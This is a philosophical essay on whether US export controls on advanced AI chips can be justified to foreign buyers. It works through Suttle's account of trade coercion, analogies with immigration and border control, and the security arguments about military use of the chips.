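Coercion is *inclusive* if it sets the terms on which people take part in productive cooperation, and *exclusive* if it keeps them out. Trade lets countries produce more in total than they could separately. Suttle argues that because this extra output comes from the differences between the partners, none of them can claim to have produced it alone, and any division of it has to start from equality. People outside the cooperation haven't contributed, so a state can meet a lower standard to justify keeping them out. It must leave them able to live minimally decent lives and to govern themselves as a people.

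Coercion can also be *self-authored*, as when citizens of a democracy are bound by laws they in some sense made, or *external*, as when those laws coerce foreigners. Suttle therefore borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's "interpersonal test", which asks whether a justification still works when the people imposing a measure offer it to the people subject to it. Governments sometimes defend emergency tariffs by saying that their voters would otherwise demand something even more protectionist. That may be a good reason for foreigners to tolerate the tariffs, but it can't justify imposing them, because the government's own citizens are creating the danger.

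Suttle uses these distinctions to separate two classes of rule. *External trade measures* are meant to work specifically by regulating international commerce. *Domestic economic measures* regulate economic activity at home, or economic activity in general. A tariff meant to help domestic widget factories is a trade measure. It works by making foreign widgets more expensive, so the government can't call the foreign makers' losses a side effect. Suttle thinks trade measures coerce foreigners directly and, in most cases, inclusively.

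He proposes a principle for each class:

- A trade measure is just only if it promotes equality of opportunity among individuals worldwide by improving the position of less advantaged people, subject to a reasonable principle of self-determination.
- A domestic measure is just whatever it does to the international distribution of wealth, provided that it doesn't impair outsiders' basic rights or another people's capacity to have decent, working institutions of its own.

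Suttle also allows trade measures to serve other ends if the communities concerned actually share them. His example is the American ban on imports of shrimp caught by methods that kill sea turtles. To justify the ban, there has to be evidence, for instance in treaties, that the producers' countries, and not only Americans, have adopted the aim of protecting turtles. A rule about whether shrimp is safe to eat needs no such evidence, because it concerns what Americans themselves consume.

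### Two rules and one hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lima, Peru, has ordered a hundred advanced chips for a system that reads medical scans, and the United States is considering two rules.

The first is a cap Congress sets on how much computing anyone may use to train a model in the United States, whoever owns the developer and wherever its customers are. The cap could leave hospitals with fewer chips, even though it reduces demand from developers. Suppose the chipmaker had planned a production run mainly for American training clusters. Without their orders, the run would no longer be profitable, so the company would cancel it, including the hospital's hundred chips.

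The second is a congressional ban on selling advanced chips abroad, which leaves Americans free to train models of any size. The production run goes ahead, and American companies buy all of it. The hospital loses the same hundred chips, and its radiologists have the same backlog of scans.

Nagel would treat the two rules alike, since neither violates anyone's human rights. So would a cosmopolitan who looks only at what happens to the hospital, although she might condemn both. Under Suttle's principles, the two rules need different justifications. The cap would make just as much sense in a country that traded with nobody, and it would work equally well if the hospital found other chips. Self-determination is therefore enough to justify the cap, unless losing the chips would deny patients something they have a basic right to. In that case the United States might have to adapt the cap, perhaps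 by guaranteeing a supply to hospitals. The ban makes no sense without foreign buyers, because it works by stopping sales to them. To justify it, the United States has to give the hospital a reason it can share.

Under Suttle's principles, the Peruvians can demand more justification for the ban, which applies only to outsiders' purchases, than for the cap. On the common view, they can demand little for either rule because they are outsiders. This doesn't mean that a state generally owes foreigners more than its own citizens, since American developers could still demand a full domestic justification for the cap. But political incentives favor the rule that is harder to justify to foreigners, because developers would lobby against a cap, while the ban might even make their chips cheaper.

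The actual American controls are clearly trade measures. They single out customers by location and headquarters, and they don't limit how much computing power American companies may use for training.

### Security as a shared end

Read strictly, Suttle's first principle would rule out nearly every security control, because few aim to help the world's less advantaged people. But in a footnote on pollution and climate change, he writes that preventing outsiders from physically harming a community's members may be a legitimate reason to coerce those outsiders. He adds that such arguments are often better put in terms of equality or self-determination, which would make clear that outsiders have an equal claim to protection from harm by insiders.

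Safety from attack is about as good a candidate for a shared end as there could be. People in Lima have as much to fear from an engineered disease as people in Chicago. But if the United States may withhold chips to protect its people, it would have to accept the same argument from other countries, including from China if it withheld rare earth metals.

"Security" can also mean military superiority, which two rivals can't both have. A Chinese citizen can share the aim that nobody attacks anybody, but not the aim that the United States should always be able to defeat China. The dangers that the Bureau lists in the November 2026 rule also differ in how far outsiders can share the aim of preventing them. The danger from weapons of mass destruction comes closest to meeting Suttle's standard of evidence, since most states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Espionage falls much further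 short, since most large states practise it and so object mainly to being spied on themselves.

Under the interpersonal test, an American official might tell the hospital that chips are dangerous because governments and companies are racing to build powerful AI. But American companies are among the leaders of that race, so the official would be citing a danger his own side helps create. The argument could still succeed if the danger would exist without those companies. Otherwise, the United States has to justify its own part in the race before it can use the race as a reason to restrict others.

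Even if the hospital fully shares the goal of preventing attacks, it can ask how keeping a hundred chips from its radiology department helps prevent them. Pointing out that attacks are terrible doesn't answer that question.

### Caps and charges on sales

The United States has to justify how an inclusive export control affects who gains from trade. It doesn't have to show that an exclusive control helps the world's less advantaged, but the control still has to serve an end that the excluded people can share, because it coerces them directly.

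Some of the January 2026 conditions for selling H200 chips to China are clearly inclusive. The 25% charge diverts part of the gains from each sale. The volume limit ties shipments to China to American sales, which caps China's share relative to the United States'. The charge does badly under Suttle's principle if the money goes into general American spending, because it shifts gains from trade towards the country that is richer per person. It would do better if the government spent the money on computing for hospitals and universities in poor countries.

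Oddly, this seems to imply that the American government took on a heavier burden of justification when it replaced a near-total refusal with a taxed sale, even though the change gave Chinese buyers an option they had lacked. Suttle can avoid this result by saying that the earlier refusal was inclusive too. He argues that stopping trade in one product moves cooperation between two economies to other products rather than ending it, and that trade restrictions often aim at a better position in later trade. An export ban meant to give American AI companies a head start would be an example.

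The second argument is convincing, but the first would also apply to immigration restrictions, which Suttle uses as his main example of exclusion. A country that admits no migrants can still trade with the countries they would come from, so by the same reasoning its border controls only move cooperation from labour to goods. The university in Wuhan also gains nothing from the fact that other Chinese organisations still sell furniture to Americans. Suttle accepts that a limited number of trade measures may be exclusive, but he doesn't discuss which. A flat refusal to sell advanced chips to a particular buyer looks like one of them, while the charge and the volume limit do not.

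### When the effects are the same

The hospital in Lima might reply that it makes no difference whether its loss was a means or a side effect, since its patients wait just as long. Suttle acknowledges that the doctrine of double effect is controversial, but he thinks its underlying idea should appeal even to people who reject the doctrine, because so much liberal thought since Kant holds that we shouldn't use people for purposes that aren't theirs.

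But governments have mixed purposes. Suttle adapts a method from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, attributing to a measure the purpose that makes the best sense of it in light of the values of the people who adopted it. He doesn't try to discover what individual legislators had in mind. The method is difficult to apply to the American chip rules because security explains many of the restrictions, but a 25% charge doesn't make a chip any less dangerous. Looking for the best interpretation according to American values may also produce one that is too favorable to the United States.

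A ban broader than its purpose raises another problem. Suppose Congress wants only to keep chips from hostile armies, but bans all foreign sales because inspectors can't reliably trace chips after delivery. The hospital's loss then contributes nothing to the aim, which would be served just as well if the hospital had its chips and kept them. In Quinn's terms the hospital is close to a bystander. Yet the ban deliberately regulates its purchase, and for Suttle that is enough to make the coercion direct. A protective tariff doesn't raise this problem, because the government needs the foreign sellers it targets to lose sales, whereas a security control may target many people whose loss the government doesn't need. Their most reasonable request is for an exception, such as a licence for buyers who can show how they will use the chips. If the government could offer one cheaply and safely but doesn't,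 it can no longer justify refusing them by appealing to security.

Purpose also matters to someone who cares only about effects, because it helps predict what a government will do next. Suppose the hospital finds a Korean company that can supply similar chips. American officials have no reason to interfere under the cap, but under the ban they may have reason to stop that sale too, particularly if the Korean factory uses American tools. The controls on China have expanded in this way, covering first shipments, then foreign subsidiaries, and then rented computing. The cap and the ban may therefore deny the hospital the same hundred chips in the first year but very different numbers after that.

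## Where the comparison with border control holds and fails

Most people think a country may turn away foreigners who want to settle there, even harmless ones, without showing that each of them would do damage. If a government could refuse to supply chips on the same basis, it wouldn't have to explain how a hundred chips in a hospital in Lima endanger anyone. The argument would go like this:

1. A legitimate state may exclude foreigners from its territory.
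2. Advanced technology made in a state is like its territory in the ways that matter.
3. So a legitimate state may exclude foreigners from that technology.

Philosophers dispute the first premise, and those who accept it do so for different reasons. Those reasons also matter for the second premise, because chips are relevantly like territory only if the reason for closing the territory also applies to chips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010), defenders of closed borders typically argue only that some states may sometimes exclude some would-be immigrants, which is less than the first premise suggests. The comparison can't justify a broader right over chips than a government has over its borders.

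### Reasons for closing a territory

In *Spheres of Justice*, Michael Walzer argues that people can't keep up a distinctive common life unless they can decide who joins it. He compares countries to clubs, where existing members choose new ones, and to families, which have ties to relatives they never chose. He thinks that if states stopped controlling admission, neighbourhoods would do it themselves, creating "a thousand petty fortresses". Without such control, there could be no "communities of character", his term for lasting associations whose members have a special commitment to one another.

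Critics reply that people exaggerate how distinctive their culture is and forget that it is changing anyway. Citizens may have an interest in cultural continuity without having a right to it. The argument also justifies excluding only immigrants who would change the culture, so it might not apply to many Canadians moving to the United States.

This argument doesn't carry over to a chip sale, whatever its merits for immigration, because the university in Wuhan would not join the American community by buying 800 chips. Walzer thinks states are largely free to choose their trading partners, but he calls the right to choose an admissions policy "more basic", because it settles who belongs to the community that does the trading. A defender of export controls might welcome the claim about trading partners. But Walzer mentions trade only in passing, alongside honouring foreign artists, and he doesn't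 discuss a government that stops its own citizens from trading with a willing foreigner.

Christopher Heath Wellman, in *Immigration and Freedom of Association*, defends a presumptive right to exclude. He argues that legitimate states have a right to self-determination, which includes freedom of association and therefore the freedom not to associate. We would be outraged if a woman had to marry the man her father picked, and Wellman thinks a political community that can't choose its new members lacks self-determination in a similar way. Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, objects that this argument depends on an account of collective rights that doesn't fit states. Sarah Fine and other critics point out that a state does more than deny migrants citizenship. It also keeps them off its territory by force, and a chess club's right to refuse someone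 membership doesn't include a right to drive him out of town.

Wellman's argument seems easier to apply to export controls, because trading is a way of associating. Fine's objection also has less force here, since the government can block a sale without excluding the buyer from any territory. But the American company, not the government, would be associating with Wuhan, so the government resembles the father in Wellman's example more than the daughter.

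Joseph Carens made a similar point about immigration in 1987. He argued that, on libertarian premises, a government that keeps out Mexican workers whom an American farmer wants to hire interferes with the farmer's rights as well as theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that property rights have limits, and that a farmer can't, for example, take over the enforcement of criminal law on his own land. There is also a good reason for a limit here, because the workers will live among the farmer's neighbours and may eventually vote with them. His decision therefore affects the community's future membership. A chip sale doesn't, so other Americans have a comparable stake in it only if it could harm them, for instance by helping a foreign army. In that case the government's reason for blocking the sale is the danger, and freedom of association adds nothing to it.

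In his dissertation, *Justice in Immigration*, Ryan Pevnick argues that citizens have a right to exclude because they built their state's institutions and so have a special claim to them. In his later book, he calls this "associative ownership". In one of his examples, a territory voluntarily joins a richer state, receives better infrastructure and then tries to secede. The richer state's citizens seem to have some claim to the infrastructure they paid for.

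Alex Sager, reviewing *Immigration and the Constraints of Justice*, asks whether this kind of ownership gives some citizens a larger share of the state than others, and whether the state owes compensation to people who emigrate. He also notes that newcomers generally don't use up benefits like law enforcement, and that the state can tax them for their share. A second review, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that many babies are citizens even though they have contributed nothing. It also criticises Pevnick for not settling whether citizens may give away or sell their stake.

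Pevnick's argument is the most promising of these for export controls because American taxpayers have funded research and universities that chip companies depend on. It suits chips better than territory in two respects. Chips, unlike land, are made by people. Also, newcomers may leave existing members' benefits intact, but a chip sent to China is no longer available in the United States. This second point doesn't apply to model weights, which can be copied.

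But if contributing creates ownership, foreigners own part of the technology too, since Dutch engineers built the lithography machines and Taiwanese workers run the factories. Mathias Risse's *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration* describes a broader view, held by some philosophers, that each generation inherits both the natural world and humanity's social wealth in common. On that view, no nation owns the physics and mathematics behind a chip.

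Public investment in the chip industry does not easily justify an export ban. It might entitle Americans to a share of the proceeds, which would be one defence of the 25% charge on H200 sales, or to priority during a shortage. But it doesn't explain why a buyer in Portugal may buy the chips and one in Wuhan may not, if neither did more to build the industry.

*Immigration, Jurisdiction, and Exclusion* (Blake, 2013) bases the right to exclude migrants on the obligations they would impose on residents. Because border guards have guns, Michael Blake argues, a state has to justify exclusion to the people it excludes, as moral equals. He holds that states must respect human rights everywhere, but generally have to protect and fulfil them only within their own jurisdiction. A woman who moves from Sweden to Norway therefore gives Norwegians new duties, such as paying for the police who protect her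 and sitting on juries if someone attacks her. Blake thinks people have a presumptive right not to have others impose obligations on them without their consent. Norwegians may therefore refuse her entry as long as Sweden protects her rights, even if her arrival would make them richer.

*Immigration Restrictions and the Right to Avoid Unwanted Obligations* (Hidalgo 2014) denies that people have such a right. Parents who have a child give their fellow citizens a duty to protect it, and when members of an isolated tribe have children, everyone on Earth acquires a duty not to harm them. If the right existed, as Blake claims, these parents would at least presumptively violate other people's rights, which seems absurd. Blake answers that people's control over their own bodies matters more than the right to avoid obligations. Hidalgo replies that this explains why we may not stop the parents, but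 not why they have violated no one's rights. He adds the case of a man who breeds horses. Breeding them gives everyone a duty not to torture them, but it doesn't involve the man's control over his own body.

Hidalgo's objection seems sound, but Blake's argument would not support export controls even if it succeeded. The university in Wuhan stays in China after it buys the chips, so the United States acquires no duty to police its campus. The American company may have to honour a warranty, but it agreed to do so.

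Carens rejects the first premise. He compares citizenship in a rich democracy to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. A common reply is that rich countries can share their wealth without opening their borders, just as we may think Jeff Bezos should give money to the poor without thinking he should adopt them. Walzer similarly suggests that a community could cut off immigration sooner if it were willing to export some of its surplus wealth.

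That reply is awkward for anyone who wants to model export controls on border controls. It makes closed borders more acceptable because wealth can still leave the country. A state that keeps out poor foreigners and also refuses to sell them its most productive goods has to do its share in some other way. It could send money, but money won't help the hospital in Lima much if nobody may sell it the computers it needs.

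### From territory to technology

A migrant usually needs somewhere to live, work and be safe, while a chip buyer needs a product and can often find another. Exclusion therefore tends to harm the migrant more, which might make export controls easier to justify. But admitting a migrant also commits the community to more. Walzer takes admission so seriously because he thinks a democracy must offer citizenship to the immigrants it lets in, or else its citizens would rule over them like tyrants. A state that permits a chip sale takes on no such obligation to the buyer. Both sides have less at stake in a chip sale than in immigration, so the difference between people and goods doesn't by itself favour the government.

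The direction of movement also matters. Immigration rules stop people from coming in, while export controls stop things from going out. For people, Walzer thinks restricting entry and restricting exit are morally very different. A club can choose its members but can't stop them from resigning, and a state can't stop its citizens from leaving except in a national emergency. Restricting entry can protect a group of people who are committed to one another, but restricting exit replaces that commitment with force. If export controls were like emigration controls, the comparison with borders would count heavily against them.

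However, export controls on chips restrict the freedom of the seller rather than of the thing being controlled, and the seller's managers can still emigrate. We also let governments keep goods in the country in circumstances where we wouldn't let them keep people. Few would object if a country suffering a famine banned grain exports, but a ban on doctors leaving a country with too few of them is much more controversial. Gillian Brock noted in 2009 that Africa had 13% of the world's people but only 3% of its doctors. Even so, many people think an emigration ban would restrict the doctors' liberty too much. Brock suggests that the countries recruiting them should pay compensation instead.

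The right to emigrate doesn't rule out export controls, but a state's right to choose new members doesn't support them either, because it gives the state no reason to control what leaves. A famine justifies a ban on grain exports because people at home need the food. To use the same argument for chips, the United States would have to show that Americans urgently need the ones it keeps from being exported. Controls on knowledge come closer to restricting emigration. If a government forbade a chip designer to do any work in Wuhan, she could still move there, but she would have to give up her profession.

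The phrase "technology made there" in the second premise raises a further problem. A territory lies inside one state's borders, but a leading chip may be designed in California and made in Taiwan with a Dutch machine. If contributing something essential to a chip entitled a state to decide who gets it, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have the same right as the United States, and their decisions could conflict. The comparison with territory works better for each country's own contribution. It might justify the Netherlands in refusing to export a lithography machine, or the United States in refusing to export design software, but it doesn't so easily justify the United States in deciding what a Taiwanese company may do with a finished chip in Taiwan.

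Self-determination, which both Walzer and Wellman rely on, counts against export controls that govern conduct abroad. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* treats it as a limit on such laws, and reports that critics condemn them as "legal imperialism" because they let powerful states dominate weaker ones. Malaysians can claim the same right as Americans to run their own affairs without interference from the other country.

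The headquarters test makes the controls even less like border control, because it applies to a customer in whatever country it operates. Immigration law also attaches a status to people wherever they live, and a Chinese citizen who works for a Chinese company in Singapore may need a visa to visit the United States. But the visa requirement only restricts her entry to the United States, while the headquarters test can keep her employer out of a building in Johor, Malaysia. An equivalent US border rule would forbid a landlord in Johor to let a flat to a Chinese company because the building had American lifts.

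### Fines on airlines

One border control practice does work much like this. Many countries penalise airlines and ferry companies that bring in passengers without the right documents. Under a British law of 1999, for example, the carrier has to pay the government for each such passenger. Airline staff therefore check passports and visas at the departure airport and turn away people without the right ones, including some who would have claimed asylum in Britain.

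The roles in border control correspond closely to those in the chip trade. The airline is like the data-centre owner in Johor, the migrant is like a Chinese company that wants to rent computing power, and the country of departure is like Malaysia.

Bloom and Risse (2014), in *Examining hidden coercion at state borders*, argue that the fines subject migrants to "hidden coercion", which is unjustified even if states may use force at their own borders. (This is Verena Risse, not Mathias.) Blake instead thinks the state coerces only the airline, because an act of coercion belongs to whoever performs it.

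The political theorist Ludvig Beckman took a position between these in 2024. He agrees with Bloom and Risse that the state coerces the migrants, since someone who hires a hitman is responsible for murder without pulling the trigger. But merely helping to cause coercion is not enough. If the police fine a speeding father and he takes out his anger on his children, the police have not coerced the children. The state coerces the migrants because it intends the airline to turn them away, as the client intends the hitman to kill.

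The United States likewise intends the Johor owner to turn Chinese customers away, so by Beckman's reasoning it is responsible when he does. But airline staff may physically stop a passenger at the gate, whereas the owner only declines to open an account. The United States may therefore be responsible for a refusal rather than for coercing the customer.

But Beckman doesn't think the fines' coerciveness makes them illegitimate, because he thinks legitimacy depends on whether a state is justified in the authority it claims over people. States also rule without threats, as when they set the conditions for a valid marriage or contract, and when they do use force, we still ask whether they had the authority to do so. Beckman argues that a state that fines airlines claims no such authority over migrants abroad. The law places duties only on airlines, so a passenger who refuses to show a passport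 at check-in hasn't broken it. The law doesn't alter migrants' legal powers either, since they already had no legal power to travel to that state. The fines may still be unjust, but Beckman treats that as a separate question.

The Chinese customer is in the same position as the migrant, since the American rule doesn't require the customer to do anything. By Beckman's test, the United States therefore isn't ruling the customer illegitimately, though it may be treating the customer unjustly.

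Beckman says that when a state fines an airline, it doesn't claim authority over the airline abroad either, but only induces it to cooperate. That is plausible for an airline, which incurs the fine by landing passengers in Britain, but not for the Johor owner. He may never do anything in the United States, yet he needs an American licence before he can supply certain customers from his own building. This seems clearly to be a claim to authority over someone abroad.

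Beckman might answer that the United States lacks *de facto* authority in Malaysia. A state has that kind of authority only if enough people believe they ought to obey it, rather than fear the consequences of disobeying. He thinks standards of legitimacy apply only to states that have it. *Legitimacy at sea. Authority and extraterritorial border controls* (Beckman 2025) applies the same condition to ships that intercept migrants in international waters and finds that states may not always meet it.

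The condition has the odd consequence that Malaysian data-centre owners can't call American rules illegitimate if they obey them only because they fear losing their chips, but could if they respected the rules more. It seems more sensible to say that a government acts illegitimately when it claims an authority it doesn't have.

Beckman instead applies the charge of illegitimacy to the state where the airline turns people away. That state controls what businesses do on its soil and permits the checks by not forbidding them. In the chip case, that state is Malaysia, which could forbid its data centres to refuse customers on American orders. The European Union did something similar in 1996, when it forbade European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba.

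This argument has some merit, since a Malaysian owner can reasonably ask his own government why it lets another state regulate his business. But the Malaysian government isn't deciding freely, because it wants American chips and faces the threat of American trade restrictions. In migration control, too, powerful states pressure weaker ones and then describe the result as friendly cooperation. If the client in Beckman's own hitman example shares the blame for the killing, then a government that presses another to permit something shares the blame for the permission, and much of the responsibility still lies with Washington.

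How much Malaysia is still to blame depends on what it permits. The charge against countries that host airline checks is serious because some of the passengers are fleeing persecution. A Chinese software company that can't train its model in Johor has usually lost much less than a refugee who can't board a flight.

### Urgent need

Even philosophers who think states may generally exclude foreigners usually make an exception for refugees. Walzer bases this partly on a principle of mutual aid, under which we must help a stranger if the need is urgent and the risk and burden to us are fairly low. He thinks a country owes more under this principle than a person does, because it can take in strangers without its citizens having to share their home lives with them. Pevnick would also admit people who can't earn a decent living where they were born, although a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical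 Reviews objects that he doesn't consider whether rich countries could help them in other ways.

Anyone who bases a right to withhold technology on the right to control borders has to accept this exception too. What it requires for chips is less obvious. Walzer observes that refugees need membership in a safe country, which he calls a "non-exportable good", so other countries can help them only by taking them in. (Critics answer that other countries can sometimes protect people where they are, as the no-fly zone over northern Iraq did for the Kurds.) Chips are exportable, so the United States could meet an urgent need for them without admitting anyone. But few people need chips as such. Patients in Lima need someone to read their scans, and an American company might do this over a network. The duty is to meet the need, so a government that refuses to export chips can still fulfil it by offering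 something that works as well.

The size of the risk matters too. The hundred chips in the Lima example fall far below the computing threshold in the November 2026 rule. A hospital that asks for so few chips, and lets inspectors check that they are still there, poses little risk. A Chinese hospital group could also rent a similar amount of computing power from a data centre abroad without triggering the rule. A request for 10,000 chips would be harder to grant, even for an excellent medical purpose, because the buyer could also use them for many other things.

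Walzer's discussion of "White Australia", the policy of keeping out non-European immigrants, suggests a way to judge how much a country may hold back. He argues that Australians might have been entitled to the land their way of life required, but not to vast empty spaces that starving people needed. By the same reasoning, a country could not justifiably leave a large stock of chips idle while people abroad needed them to fight an epidemic. The argument is weaker against a country that is using its chips, since it would have to give up something it values.

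### Equal treatment of applicants

Walzer's treatment of that case also troubled many readers, because he didn't object to the policy's racism as such. His critics disagree about what was wrong with the policy. David Miller says that a state owes an explanation to the immigrants it refuses, and that it insults them if it cites their race, which has no bearing on anything important to the society they want to join. Carens argues that people may pick their friends as they like but a state must treat individuals equally. In a 2003 essay, Blake argued that the policy wronged people already in the country, because an Australia that refuses all Asians tells its Asian citizens that they are second-class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his account can't explain what would be wrong with the policy in a country with no Asian citizens.

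The headquarters test does fairly well by these standards. It doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry or citizenship. Where a company is headquartered may also matter for security, if the government there can order it to hand over what it has. And states commonly give some trading partners better terms than others without insulting anyone.

The greater risk comes from how suppliers apply the test. A nervous supplier might refuse anyone with a Chinese name rather than investigate who owns or controls each customer. This would wrong those customers in the way Miller describes, and if some of them were Chinese Americans, Blake's objection would apply as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security could reduce the risk by stating clearly which checks are enough.

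Miller's demand for a relevant explanation also applies to the licence exemption for American-owned data centres. The Bureau could defend the exemption by saying that it can more easily inspect and punish an American parent company. This reason is relevant, but weaker if a Malaysian company offers to accept the same reporting duties, open its building to inspectors and put up a large bond. If the Bureau still treated the two companies differently, it would need to show what risk remained.

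## Preventing attack and refusing to assist repression

A government can refuse to supply some foreigners without claiming a general right to exclude foreigners. A shopkeeper should refuse to sell a rifle to a man who has just threatened his neighbour, whether the man is a stranger or the shopkeeper's own cousin. Most of the official reasons for the first chip controls likewise concerned the harm that buyers might do with the chips.

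### The reasons given in October 2022

When it introduced the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military. It said that better computing made planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and improved autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to run surveillance tools that tracked citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The Bureau therefore put most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 names the protection of human rights as an American foreign policy interest, which gave the Bureau a statutory basis for its concern about surveillance.

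The Bureau's reasons support two arguments. The prevention argument is that withholding chips makes an attack less likely. The complicity argument is that a seller shouldn't provide the means of persecution, even if the persecution would happen anyway. If the buyer can easily get equally good chips elsewhere, the prevention argument fails, but the complicity argument may still hold.

### What the prevention argument has to show

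The prevention argument needs four claims:

1. *Material help.* The chips would significantly help someone carry out a serious and wrongful attack.
2. *Lower risk.* Refusing to supply them would make the attack less likely or less severe.
3. *Proportionate cost.* The reduction in risk is large enough to justify what the refusal costs innocent people.
4. *No milder measure.* Nothing less restrictive would reduce the risk about as well.

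The word "wrongful" matters because a country can modernise its army without attacking anyone. The American military buys AI chips too. In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen describes how Project Maven, the US Department of Defense's pathfinding AI programme, came to spend a significant share of its budget of over $250 million a year on AI computing. To object to similar Chinese purchases, the United States has to argue that China would use stronger forces wrongfully, for example to invade Taiwan. The nuclear concern also depends on how China would use its forces. The Bureau cited an intelligence assessment that China was building a larger missile force that would be harder to destroy, but such a force could deter a war as well as help to fight one.

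The philosopher Cécile Fabre gives the fullest account of when a state may stop trade for reasons like these. In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), she argues that people have a presumptive right to trade with one another, including across borders, so a state that interferes has to justify itself to both sides of the sale. Hecht (2020), reviewing *Economic Statecraft*, sets out her grounds for interfering anyway:

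- People whose trade contributes to human rights violations have no right to that trade, so stopping it doesn't wrong them.
- People who don't contribute may still have to bear some of the cost, because they owe help to the victims or have benefited from the injustice.
- Completely innocent people may have to bear costs if this is the lesser of two evils.

Fabre writes about enforcing human rights rather than national defence, but her reasoning also applies to defence because an unjust attack kills people who have a right not to be killed. A weapons laboratory planning such an attack could not fairly complain about losing its chips, nor could a company that knowingly supplied it. But if the university in Wuhan does harmless work, its complaint is fair, and a defender of the controls can only answer that its loss is the lesser evil. The case for the controls therefore depends on how much danger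 they remove.

Fabre also defends "secondary sanctions", by which a state restricts people outside its jurisdiction. In her view, people have duties to one another regardless of borders, and preventing grave violations can matter more than respecting another state's authority. This gives the United States a better answer to the Malaysian data-centre owner than the comparison with borders did. If a customer would use the owner's chips to kill people unjustly, the owner can't defend the contract by pointing out that his building is in Johor. The strength of this answer depends on the evidence about the customer.

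### Evidence of military use

Much of the evidence comes from the Chinese military's published requests to suppliers. In a study cited by Allen, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 21,088 military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified American products. After the 2022 controls, the non-profit C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for the *New York Times* and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Several were already on the Entity List for supporting the military.

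WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, published on 1 June 2026, draws on a larger collection of over 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. It reports that more than 540 of these named a specific chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177 of them, and the newer H100 in 58. In January 2024, a unit of the Cyberspace Force, the military's cyber branch, asked for A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program.

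*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick (April 2026), describes individual requests in more detail. In May 2025, a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research on modelling infrared and electromagnetic signatures. In July 2024, another unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours from a supplier with A100s or the older V100s.

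The Chinese military also benefits indirectly from American chips, through models that civilian companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one to control groups of unmanned vehicles and another for "psychological attack". In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools.

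The closest link to actual fighting concerns Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company. The United States has sanctioned it for supporting Russian operations in Ukraine and accuses it of helping Iran attack American forces. CNBC reported on 3 December 2026 that the company had used Nvidia chips to develop technology for analysing satellite images, according to *Nvidia Chips Trained AI at Chinese Firm Accused of Helping Iran* (The Intellectualist, 2026). It is still an inference that the chips made any particular attack more effective.

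Nvidia disputes the importance of such findings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military can't rely on American chips and doesn't need them. A spokesman, John Rizzo, said advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the procurement documents mention (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*). Rizzo is right that nobody could train a leading model with sixteen H100s, but the laboratory wanted them for work with existing models, and a small number may be enough for that.

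Huang's claim that the military doesn't want American chips is hard to reconcile with hundreds of requests for them. However, a request doesn't prove that the chips arrived, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how many American chips the military uses. The records support the claim of material help but don't show how much.

The indirect route also makes the prevention argument harder to limit. If a civilian model counts as military help because the army later adopts it, almost any Chinese AI company could be a military supplier without intending to be. The argument then supports slowing the whole Chinese AI industry, which harms far more innocent people than keeping chips from weapons laboratories does.

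### Controlling a use, a user or a country

A state can forbid exports for a particular purpose, such as designing missiles. It can also forbid sales to particular buyers, as the Entity List does, or restrict sales to a whole country.

Controls on end use target the wrongdoing most directly and don't restrict innocent buyers. They are difficult to apply because the same chip can forecast the weather one day and simulate a missile the next without being physically modified. The Bureau argued in 2022 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, makes it harder for sellers to tell what they are contributing to. The Bureau's older end-use rules generally applied only to sellers who knew their products would be put to a prohibited use.

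Banning sales to particular buyers fails if they can buy through someone else. Allen says American companies complied with the earlier rules against supplying military users, but networks of resellers inside China reliably got the chips to the military anyway. WireScreen describes companies with a single employee that exist only to bid for one listed buyer, and others that switched from trading food to distributing chips on the day they changed their names. Some genuine institutions are also hard to classify. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that institutes without well-documented defence links were winning contracts for AI products with clear military uses.

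A country-wide restriction avoids these problems by not trying to tell buyers apart, but it also blocks harmless buyers. In a made-up example, 1,000 Chinese organisations want advanced chips, 980 for harmless uses and 20 for weapons. A country-wide restriction would refuse all 980 harmless buyers. Officials who screen buyers individually would mistakenly refuse only 98 of them and correctly refuse 16 of the 20 weapons buyers. If there are resellers, however, 12 of those 16 would get their chips anyway.

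| Rule | Harmless buyers refused | Weapons buyers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, no resellers | 98 | 16 |
| Screening, with resellers | 98 | 4 |
| Country-wide ban that nobody evades | 980 | 20 |

Without resellers, replacing the screening with a ban stops four more weapons buyers and denies chips to 882 more harmless buyers, or about 220 for each additional weapons buyer stopped. With resellers, the ban stops 16 more weapons buyers and denies chips to the same number of harmless ones, or about 55 for each. Allen's claim about resellers therefore matters, because it can make a ban look four times as worthwhile. But resellers may also defeat the ban, and these figures don't measure how well the real controls work.

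The ratios alone are not enough to determine whether the ban is proportionate, because that also depends on the harm it prevents. Denying chips to 55 hospitals and universities might be justified to stop one buyer from designing a much more destructive weapon, but it would be much harder to justify if the buyer only wanted to plan its fuel deliveries more efficiently. The Bureau's 2022 reasons include both nuclear weapons and logistics, and a control that is proportionate to the first danger may not be proportionate to the second.

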